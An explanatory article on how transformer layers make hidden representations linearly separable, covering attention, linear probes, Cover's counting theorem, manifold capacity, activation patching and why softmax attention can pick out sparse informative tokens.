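# How transformer layers make representations linearly separable, and why prompts can steer the output

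## What does it mean for a transformer's representations to be linearly separable?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and then changes those vectors layer by layer. Most large language models are transformers. They predict one piece of text at a time, and the last step of each prediction is a linear map from a vector to a score for each possible next piece. Two classes of vectors, such as those a model computes for favourable and unfavourable film reviews, are *linearly separable* if a flat boundary can divide them without error. A linear last step can reliably distinguish the two classes only if they are already linearly separable, so the earlier layers have to make them so.

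Most of the evidence on how transformer layers make representations linearly separable comes from open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect. Applying it to larger commercial systems is extrapolation.

### From a prompt to hidden states

The right continuation of the prompt "The film was not good. Sentiment:" is "negative". A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word pieces and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt becomes eight tokens (The, film, was, not, good, the full stop, Sentiment, the colon), or a few more if "Sentiment" is not a single token in the vocabulary. Each token then gets its embedding, a vector that the model learned in training and that is the same in every sentence, so "good" starts with the same vector here as in a rave review.

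*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which added a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's place in the sequence. Many later models include position during the attention step instead. The original transformer was a translation model, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. The GPT models and most of their successors keep only the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for this decoder-only design, and the ones below follow them in simpler notation.

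The vector that stands for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*; call it h. It had 512 entries in the 2017 model and can have more than ten thousand in a large one. Each layer changes it in two steps:

h_mid = h + Attention(norm(h))

h_new = h_mid + MLP(norm(h_mid))

Each layer adds something to the hidden state, so the old value remains part of the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and treats it as a communication channel between layers. The colon's final hidden state is its embedding plus everything the layers have added at that position. Whatever one layer adds remains until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

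The function norm keeps the numbers in a workable range. Its usual form, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by one learned constant and adds another. Llama 2 and many other recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The 2017 design normalised after each addition, but Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models normalise before each step.

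MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, another name for the *feed-forward layer*. It works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. The 2017 model had 2,048 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and its nonlinear function replaced negative numbers with zero.

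### Attention and the causal mask

Only the attention step lets one token's hidden state affect another's. It consists of several *heads*. Each head has its own matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, with which it computes three shorter vectors from every (normalised) hidden state: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position j, and turns these scores into weights:

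a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over every position m from which the head may draw. This operation, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix:

head_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

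Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries, d, in the vectors q and k. If those entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of q and k has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where training makes little progress.

For example, suppose that at "good" a head computes a score of 2 for "not" and 0 for each of the other four tokens up to and including "good" itself. Since e² is about 7.4, "not" gets a weight of 7.4/11.4, or about 0.65, and each of the others gets about 0.09. The vector that the head adds to the hidden state of "good" therefore comes mostly from "not". After this addition, "good" has a different hidden state in this sentence than in a rave review.

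Attention at "good" stops there because a decoder uses a *causal mask*, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In practice the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. The hidden state of "not" is therefore the same at every layer whether "good" or "bad" comes next, and the hidden state of "film" contains no information about the verdict. The model can first combine the negation with the adjective at "good", and only the final colon can draw on the whole prompt. An instruction can likewise change the hidden states of a review's own words only if it comes before the review.

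A single head produces one weighted average per position, which is limiting if a token needs two different things from two different places. With several heads, one can fetch the negation while another fetches the noun. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, each with vectors of 64 entries. "Attention Is All You Need" describes the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own W_O and adding up the outputs. So the heads in a layer work independently, and Attention(h) is the sum of their outputs. Elhage and colleagues also separate two parts of a head's work. W_Q and W_K determine which tokens information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what information moves and where in the vector it goes. Once the weights a_ij are fixed, the rest of the head is linear.

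### The readout

The model predicts the next token using only the last token's hidden state after the final layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this step as softmax(W_U · norm(h)). The matrix W_U, called the *readout* or unembedding, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product of a row with the normalised hidden state is that token's logit, or score, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To affect the prediction, whatever the model has computed about the film must therefore be in the colon's final hidden state, in a form that multiplication by W_U can extract.

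Write u₊ for the row that belongs to "positive" and u₋ for the row that belongs to "negative". The difference between the two scores is

(u₊ − u₋) · norm(h)

and the model prefers "positive" exactly when this number is above zero.

### Separability and margin

Two classes A and B of hidden states are linearly separable if there is a vector w and a number b such that w · h + b is positive for every h in A and negative for every h in B. The points where w · h + b equals zero form the boundary, called a *hyperplane*. It is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. In a real model, whose hidden states have thousands of dimensions, it is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The vector w is perpendicular to it.

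The *margin* is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point of either class. It measures how far the hidden states can shift before one crosses the boundary. The distance from a hidden state h to the boundary is |w · h + b| divided by the length of w.

If hidden states had only two entries, two favourable reviews might lie at (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two unfavourable ones at (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With w = (1, 1) and b = −1, the favourable reviews score 2 and 4 and the unfavourable ones both score −2, so the line where the score is zero separates them. The length of w is √2, so the margin is 2/√2, about 1.41. No other line has a larger margin, because the closest points from opposite classes, (2, 1) and (0, −1), are only 2.83 apart, and the margin can be at most half that distance.

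With a different choice of coordinates, the reviews may not be linearly separable. Let the first entry be 1 if the adjective is favourable and 0 if it is not, and let the second be 1 if there is a negation and 0 if there is not. "Good" is then (1, 0), "not good" is (1, 1), "bad" is (0, 0) and "not bad" is (0, 1). If we count "not bad" as praise, the favourable reviews occupy two opposite corners of a square and the unfavourable ones occupy the other two. No line can separate them. Both w₁ + b and w₂ + b would have to be positive, which makes their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, positive. But b and w₁ + w₂ + b would have to be negative, which makes the same sum negative. The vectors contain all the information needed for a correct answer, but a linear step cannot extract it. A nonlinear step has to rearrange the points first, and the feed-forward layers are well suited to doing this.

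Real models do move negated words to the other side. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, with favourable words at one end and unfavourable words at the other. They then tracked the negated word in 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", through the smallest GPT-2 model. Between the first and tenth layers, 96% of the words changed sides along a direction the researchers had found by clustering adjectives.

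### Why a flat boundary matters to the model

The readout is a linear classifier with w = u₊ − u₋ and b = 0, applied to the normalised hidden state. If the model uses RMSNorm, the readout is also linear in the hidden state before normalisation, because dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign and the learned constants can be absorbed into w. But separability requires only that *some* w and b exist, while the readout uses one particular w for each pair of labels. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats low accuracy as a sign that either the classes are tangled or they are well separated along a direction that the readout does not use.

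Separability also matters well before the readout, because every query, key and value is a matrix times a (normalised) hidden state, and so is the input to every neuron. Suppose a neuron computes w · h + b and replaces negative results with zero. If w and b separate two classes, the neuron gives a positive output for every member of one class and zero for every member of the other, and the rest of the layer can use that output directly. No single neuron can do this for the four corners of the square above, so the model would have to use part of the layer, or a whole earlier layer, to make the classes separable.

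A hidden state has to serve many purposes, and models seem to store more features in it than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and linear access becomes harder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (February 2026) distinguishes two properties that earlier writers often conflated. A feature is linearly *represented* if it contributes its own fixed direction to the sum, and linearly *accessible* if a linear function can recover its value from the sum. Later steps need features to be linearly accessible, and the paper shows that requiring this instead of linear representation makes a quantitative difference.

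### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. The idea goes back to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" comes close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) dates the present wording to 2022 and counts five papers with the phrase up to that year and 612 by the end of 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features that a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. Counterexamples have made the strong form hard to defend. In the best known, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place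 the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. No single direction can represent the day in this arrangement, because a circle needs two dimensions.

The weak form has the opposite problem, since any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature outside its scope. Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data for each claim, and they have a good example of why. Researchers trained a small GPT on records of the board game Othello, then tested whether a linear classifier (a linear probe) could read the board from its hidden states. The probe was right only 62 to 75% of the time when it classified pieces as black or white, but it reached 99% when it classified them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The hidden states were the same in both tests, so the lower accuracy came from testing for the wrong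 feature.

Sentiment and truth are two of the better cases for the hypothesis. When Tigges and colleagues removed their sentiment direction from a model classifying one-sentence film reviews, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. That is a large share for one direction out of many hundreds, though it leaves a quarter unexplained. For truth, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that a single hyperplane separates statements as different as the true "2 + 2 = 4" and the false "The capital city of France is Rome".

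Each day in the circle of weekdays is linearly separable from the other six, because a straight line can cut any one point on a circle off from the rest. But no line in the circle's plane can divide Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday and Thursday. Engels and colleagues still call such features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

The circle's role in the model's computation is less clear. Engels and colleagues overwrote the position on the circle at the day's token in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In early layers, this changed the answers to questions like "Two days from Monday is" almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the last token of such questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model forms its answer, and found ordinary addition. For six months after August, the model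 computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. The two results are compatible if the circle represents the day or month in the question but isn't used in the addition.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, add that the space between the days seems to be empty. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the hidden state halfway from one day towards the next changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours. In web text ending in a weekday, they also found that the hidden states for each day were widely scattered in the plane of the circle, by 0.65 of its radius, when neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. A fixed line in that plane would therefore put many of them on the wrong side. But most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days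 by the same vector. After they subtracted that shift for each context, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters appeared.

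## How is separability measured, and when does a measurement mislead?

The two results for the Othello model, 62 to 75% and 99%, are accuracies of a *linear probe*. To build one, a researcher runs labelled inputs through a model, stores one hidden state per input from a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from those hidden states. The model's weights stay fixed. If the probe also classifies new inputs accurately, a hyperplane separates the classes at that layer, at least approximately.

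Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes under this name and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. They worked on image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. This regularity surprised them, because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes separable.

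In one of their smaller experiments, probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits cut the error from 8% to 2% while all the network's weights were still random. Some of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from the input and the architecture. A researcher has to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model to tell how much training contributed.

### How often random labels are separable

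A probe on a long hidden state has thousands of adjustable weights, enough to separate points whose labels mean nothing. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact extent of the problem. There are 2^N ways to divide N points into two labelled classes. If the points lie in d dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can separate

C(N,d) = 2 Σ(k=0 to d−1) binom(N−1,k)

of them, where binom(N−1,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N−1. The points must be in *general position*, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the underlying result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

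Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Suppose we add one point to the existing N. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because tilting the hyperplane slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(N,d−1) labellings have this property. Hence C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

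An offset b adds one dimension to a probe, because b acts as the weight on an extra entry that always equals 1. For the four corners of the square in the "not good" example, N is therefore 4 and d is 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The two that are not separable are the sentiment labelling and the same labelling with its two classes swapped.

Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so d = 4,096. With at most 4,096 points, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^(N−1), so C(N,d) = 2^N and every labelling is separable. With 8,192 points, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, so a random labelling is separable half the time. That probability drops sharply around 8,192 points, from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

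Perfect accuracy on 2,000 training reviews is not evidence that a model represents sentiment, because a probe could do equally well if the labels were random. Hidden states often lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full space, which makes chance separation harder, but researchers seldom know how many dimensions to count.

### Held-out data and control tasks

A hyperplane that perfectly fits labels assigned by coin toss on half the reviews will be right about 50% of the time on the other half. A probing study should therefore report at least the probe's accuracy on held-out inputs.

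Testing a probe on new inputs isn't always enough, because the training and test inputs may share something that reveals the label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that predates the GPT models, for parts of speech. They also probed it on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every sentence. A probe can still predict these tags in new sentences if it recognises the word and has memorised its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

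A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to the word's identity.

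*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still uses selectivity to judge whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task removes the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can learn the control task. In its experiments, replacing the trained model with a random one substantially reduced accuracy on the control task, so that accuracy depends on the representation too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden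 states. The number is higher when the probe needs many weights or many examples, and researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity.

A probe still needs a control. In a sentiment study, "superb" may occur in both the training and the test reviews, and a probe that only detects the word will appear to detect sentiment. A simple check is to keep some adjectives out of the training set and test the probe on reviews that contain them.

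### Manifold capacity

A probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher trained it, for example on the penalty for large weights. Another measure, *manifold capacity*, involves no training. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) compute it directly from the labelled points.

They multiply each hidden state in one class by +1 and each in the other class by −1. A hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes exactly when all these signed points lie on the same side of it. The *cone* of the signed points is everything that one can reach by adding them up with non-negative weights. Now take a random vector t whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Π(t) be the point of the cone closest to t, which is the projection of t onto the cone. Then

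N* = the average of |Π(t)|² over many random t

capacity = 2 / N*

where the 2 is the number of classes. N* measures how wide the cone is. If the signed points all point in much the same direction, the cone is narrow, random vectors have short projections, and capacity is high. N* is also roughly the number of dimensions that the classes need. Project all the hidden states onto a random subspace with clearly more than N* dimensions, and they will usually stay separable; with clearly fewer, they usually won't. Kirsanov and colleagues describe capacity as the number of linearly decodable classes per dimension.

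For two classes, capacity is at most 4, which it reaches when all the signed points lie on a single ray. Half of all random vectors then project to zero, so N* is 1/2. At the other extreme, the cone fills the whole space, so N* equals d and no hyperplane through the origin separates the classes.

Suppose that 256 hidden states are all at right angles to each other. Any labelling of them is separable, so a probe can always fit its training data perfectly. But N* is 128, which gives a capacity of only 1/64. This N* matches Cover's count, by which a random labelling of 256 points in 128 dimensions is separable half the time. We can therefore use capacity to distinguish a meaningful grouping from one that is separable only because there are so many dimensions. With 512 such states, N* would be 256, halving the capacity, so capacities are comparable only between sets of the same size.

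However, capacity is measured without a held-out set. If all the favourable reviews in a sample happen to be longer than the unfavourable ones, length will raise the capacity just as sentiment would. Capacity can also drop close to its random baseline while probes stay above 90% accuracy, as Chun and colleagues found in some stretches of written reasoning.

### Distances and the logit lens

Some researchers measure distances between hidden states instead of looking for boundaries between classes. A *dissimilarity matrix* lists the distance between every pair of inputs. If the inputs are sorted by class, well-grouped classes appear as blocks of small numbers along the diagonal. The *silhouette score* summarizes these distances in one number. For each input, a is the average distance to the rest of its own class, and b is the average distance to the nearest other class. The input's score is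 (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The silhouette score is the average over all inputs and ranges from −1 to 1.

Both methods measure how compact the groups are, which is a different property from separability. Two long, thin, parallel clouds of points can have a clear gap between them and a silhouette near zero, because most points are far from the other members of their own class. Irrelevant variation in the hidden states can also make separable classes look scattered. Llama-3.1-8B's representations of the weekdays looked scattered until Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift caused by the preceding words.

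The *logit lens* applies the model's own readout to an earlier layer, so it doesn't require training a classifier. The researcher computes W_U · norm(h) for a hidden state h from that layer and checks which token scores highest. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* to follow predictions through the layers on puzzles about family relationships, which get harder as the number of relationships to combine grows.

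For a model with RMSNorm, perfect accuracy with the lens on a two-label task proves that the classes are separable, since the direction u₊ − u₋ then separates them. Low accuracy proves very little, because the classes may be far apart along another direction that later layers turn towards the readout.

### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

These instruments can disagree about the same hidden states, and a short derivation explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that a layer, or a researcher, applies one affine map to all hidden states:

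h′ = M h + c

where M is an invertible matrix and c a fixed vector. If w and b separate two classes of the old states, then w′ = M^(−T) w and b′ = b − w′ · c separate the new ones. (M^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of M.) To see this, put them into the formula for the score:

w′ · h′ + b′ = wᵀ M⁻¹ (M h + c) + b − wᵀ M⁻¹ c = w · h + b

An invertible affine map h ↦ M h + c preserves linear separability, because a suitably adjusted classifier gives every state the same score as before. A map that isn't invertible can destroy separability. Neither kind can make inseparable classes separable, because if w′ and b′ separate the states M h + c, then Mᵀw′ and b′ + w′ · c already separated the states h. Making inseparable classes separable therefore takes either a nonlinear step or a change that differs from one input to the next.

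The other measurements are less stable. The earlier example had favourable reviews at (2, 1) and (3, 2) and unfavourable ones at (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its signed points span the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are non-negative, so N* is 1 and capacity is 2. Suppose the fixed readout has direction (1, 1) and no offset. The table shows the results of applying three invertible affine maps to all four points.

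| Map | Separable | Capacity | Silhouette | Accuracy of the fixed readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 2 | 0.61 | 100% |
| Add (3, 3) | yes | 1 | 0.61 | 50% |
| Multiply by −1 | yes | 2 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Stretch tenfold along the direction (1, −1) | yes | 1.39 | 0.24 | 100% |

Adding (3, 3) halves the capacity because Chun and colleagues define capacity using only hyperplanes through the origin. The stretch is parallel to the boundary, so it spreads the points out along the boundary without changing the gap between the classes.

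A rise in capacity or logit-lens accuracy from one layer to the next therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has made the classes more separable. It may only have shifted, rotated or rescaled classes that were already separable. Such a change can still greatly affect the output, because the model's readout is fixed, while a new probe can be trained for each layer.

### Presence, readability and use

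A hidden state can contain information that no linear probe can read. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts to a decoder-only transformer almost surely produce different final hidden states at the last token, so that state contains nearly everything about the prompt.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these hidden states is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can always construct weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random initial weights therefore keep the prompts apart with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that no finite number of ordinary training steps changes this. The proof requires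 smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU used in the 2017 transformer. The result also fails in artificial cases, such as a model in which someone has given two tokens the same embedding.

They then searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer they tested. They counted two prompts as colliding if they were within one millionth of each other, and the closest two in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. Their algorithm also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without an error, from the hidden states at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

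Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails at the last token, the cause is not missing information. Finding a property with a sufficiently powerful probe also tells us almost nothing, because, as Hewitt and Liang had already noted, such a probe can learn any task from a lossless representation with enough data. A linear probe measures how easily information can be used. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it easy to use with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone recognize the lion in time to run away.

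A property that is easy to read from a model's representations may still not affect its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the model's internal representation during a run and see whether the output changes.

One way to test whether a model uses a component is to remove it. For example, a researcher can replace an attention head's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and run the rest of the model as usual. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on that head for the task. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still have been using the head, since another head can supply the same information. Zeros can leave the residual stream in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the average is the safer choice.

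*Activation patching*, which swaps hidden states between two runs, disturbs the model less. Take the prompts "The film was not good. Sentiment:" and "The film was not bad. Sentiment:". Copying the embedding of "bad" into the run with "good" is the same as changing the prompt, so the model gives the other answer. After the final layer, a swap at the adjective's position has no effect, because the readout uses only the colon's hidden state. In between, the effect fades as the relevant information moves from the adjective to other positions. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* counts how often such swaps flip the answer at each layer of Llama models, and finds a layer after which they mostly stop doing so. Curth and colleagues combine patching with the logit lens to follow both the emerging prediction and the movement of information between tokens.

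The third method is to add a vector. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) used probes to find directions for a user's demographic traits in four models. Since a probe can pick up a mere correlation, the paper then intervened on those directions during runs to test whether they influence the output. This kind of test needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. A positive result shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model uses it without intervention. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model uses it.

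The layers where probes read a property best can be quite different from the layers where intervening on it has the most effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise, which it has to infer over several turns. The researchers used dialogues about planning research, in which models played speakers at four levels of expertise. Probes read the partner's level best in the early layers, and their accuracy fell to near chance before the middle of the network. The researchers then injected the difference between expertise levels into the hidden states at various depths and measured how much of it reached a fixed readout in a late layer. Injecting it at the depth where probes did best had hardly any effect on the readout. When injected past the midpoint, almost all of it reached the readout, more than ten times as much.

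Part of that increase might occur with any vector, since a late injection leaves fewer layers to cancel it. However, the researchers found the transition at the same layer with a random control matched for content and with a diagnostic that uses no probe. They present the result as an initial demonstration on one model and a synthetic set of dialogues. If the result holds more widely, someone who intervened at the layer with the highest probe accuracy would find that the intervention does almost nothing.

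## How does attention make classes separable by re-weighting tokens?

Attention can make inseparable classes separable because a head computes new weights for every input. The head can put most of the weight in its average on the few tokens that indicate the class, wherever they are.

### Dilution and its cure

Suppose an input has 100 tokens. One of them, at a random position, carries the label as a value of +1 or −1. Each of the other 99 carries noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An attention head that weights every token equally computes a plain average, and the label contributes only ±0.01 to it. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √99 / 100, or about 0.05, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 58% of the time. A linear classifier with a separate weight for each position does no better, because the informative token can be at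 any position.

Now let the informative token's attention score exceed the others' by a, and let the others all have the same score. The softmax gives the informative token a weight of e^a / (e^a + 99) and each of the others 1 / (e^a + 99). The denominators cancel when we divide the signal by the noise:

signal / noise = e^a / (0.5 × √99) ≈ 0.2 × e^a

| Score advantage a | Weight on the informative token | Signal / noise | Accuracy |
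|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2 | 58% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.5 | 93% |
| 3 | 17% | 4.0 | over 99.9% |
| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 50% | 20 | practically 100% |

In the last row, the signal is 0.5 and the noise is about 0.025, so in practice a flat boundary at zero separates the classes. Most of the benefit comes much earlier, when 93% of the head's weight still goes to noise.

The head needs one direction to find the informative token and another to read its label. The token's higher score has to come from its key, which must have a feature that the other keys lack, whichever label the token carries. In a film review, "good" and "bad" could both get high scores because both are verdicts, while the value matrix W_V extracts the direction in which they differ.

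### Single-location regression

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, turned this situation into a statistical task. The input consists of L random vectors with d entries each. The vector at a random position J has mean √(d/2) k*, and all the others have mean zero. The number to predict is

Y = X_J · v* + noise

where k* and v* are unknown vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The direction k* marks the relevant token and v* reads it.

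Their predictor is a simplified attention head:

prediction = Σ_ℓ erf(λ X_ℓ · k) (X_ℓ · v)

The function erf, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 through zero, replaces the softmax to make the mathematics easier. If k = k* and v = v*, the relevant token's score grows with √d, so erf is close to 1 and leaves the token almost unchanged. The other tokens have scores near zero, so erf shrinks those tokens by a factor of about λ. Marion and colleagues proved that as d grows, the error approaches the lowest that any method could reach (the *Bayes risk*), provided that λ is suitable and L grows more slowly than d.

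The best linear predictor, which has a separate weight for every entry of every token, fails on this task. If all positions are equally likely, its performance approaches that of always predicting zero as the number of tokens L grows. Even with ten tokens, it explains only about 5% of the variance of Y, as calculated from the paper's formula for the setting used in its plots.

They also proved that gradient descent finds k* and v*, up to a joint change of sign that doesn't affect the predictions. However, the proof only covers runs that start with k at right angles to v* and v, and v at right angles to k*, which can't be arranged without already knowing k* and v*. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, and random starts did work in their simulations when λ shrank during training. With a constant λ, some runs failed.

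In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) used the actual softmax and let sequence length vary. They proved that softmax attention can still reach the Bayes risk, while linear attention, whose weights are simply 1 plus the score, cannot. When training data are limited, softmax attention is no longer optimal but still beats linear attention. They relate these results to an earlier comparison of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models without softmax attention did about as well as transformers on general language tests, but were consistently worse at retrieving a fact from a long text, where dilution should do the most harm.

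The informative tokens can also be labelled examples in the prompt. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained one-layer transformers to classify a new point from such examples. Softmax attention gives more weight to examples close to the new point, and it outperformed linear attention when the task was hard.

Marion and colleagues also tested the idea on a real model, BERT, which dates from 2018 and has 110 million parameters and no causal mask. They generated pairs of sentences like "The city is dirty. My brown cat is very cute." The label depends only on the sentiment adjective in the second sentence, so the adjective in the first is a distractor. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of the special marker token that BERT places before every input.

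Before the first layer, the marker has the same vector in every input, and the probe was right 50% of the time. Averaged over the twelve layers, its accuracy was 100% on the 15,552 training sentences. By Cover's count, the probability that random labels for that many points in general position would be linearly separable in 768 dimensions is practically zero. The probe's average accuracy was 95% on new sentences with the same patterns and sentiment adjectives, and between 64% and 75% on three harder test sets, which had unfamiliar adjectives, an unfamiliar sentence structure, or both.

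The marker's vector starts out the same for every sentence, so any information about the sentence that the probe used must have reached the vector through attention. But the experiment doesn't isolate re-weighting, because BERT's feed-forward layers also transformed the result, and even an untrained BERT would mix some of the sentence into the marker's vector. The drop on the harder test sets suggests that the probe relied partly on particular words and sentence patterns.

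### How weak a signal attention can find

In single-location regression, the relevant token stands out strongly because its mean grows with √d. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, asked how weak the signal can be. Each input consists of L tokens of Gaussian noise. In the positive class, R randomly placed tokens also contain a fixed unit vector ξ scaled by a strength θ. They compare this to a scan in which a lesion appears on a few patches.

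The comparison covers three classifiers, each ending in a linear step. The vectorised classifier joins all L tokens, each of dimension d, into one vector of length Ld. The pooled classifier averages the tokens. The attention classifier takes a softmax-weighted average, with scores that depend on a trainable query vector q.

For long sequences and a fixed R, Barnfield and colleagues proved that the error of both linear baselines vanishes only if θ grows faster than √L. If θ grows more slowly than √L, the baselines do no better than always guessing the more common class. The attention classifier's error vanishes as long as θ exceeds √(2 ln L) by some fixed percentage. The largest of L random noise values is roughly √(2 ln L), so above this threshold the informative token stands out from even the most misleading noise token.

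For example, let L = 10,000, R = 1 and θ = 8, with both classes equally common. The best pooled classifier is right 51.6% of the time. A head with q = ξ and very large scores selects the token that extends furthest in the direction of ξ. If the final step classifies the input as positive when that token's value exceeds 4.9, it is right about 99.7% of the time.

The softmax is essential here. Barnfield and colleagues proved that if each token's weight depends only on its own score, through a function that rises from 0 to 1 and is positive at zero, the classifier again needs a signal of order √L. Marion and colleagues' result with erf is consistent with this because erf is zero at zero and their signal is much stronger.

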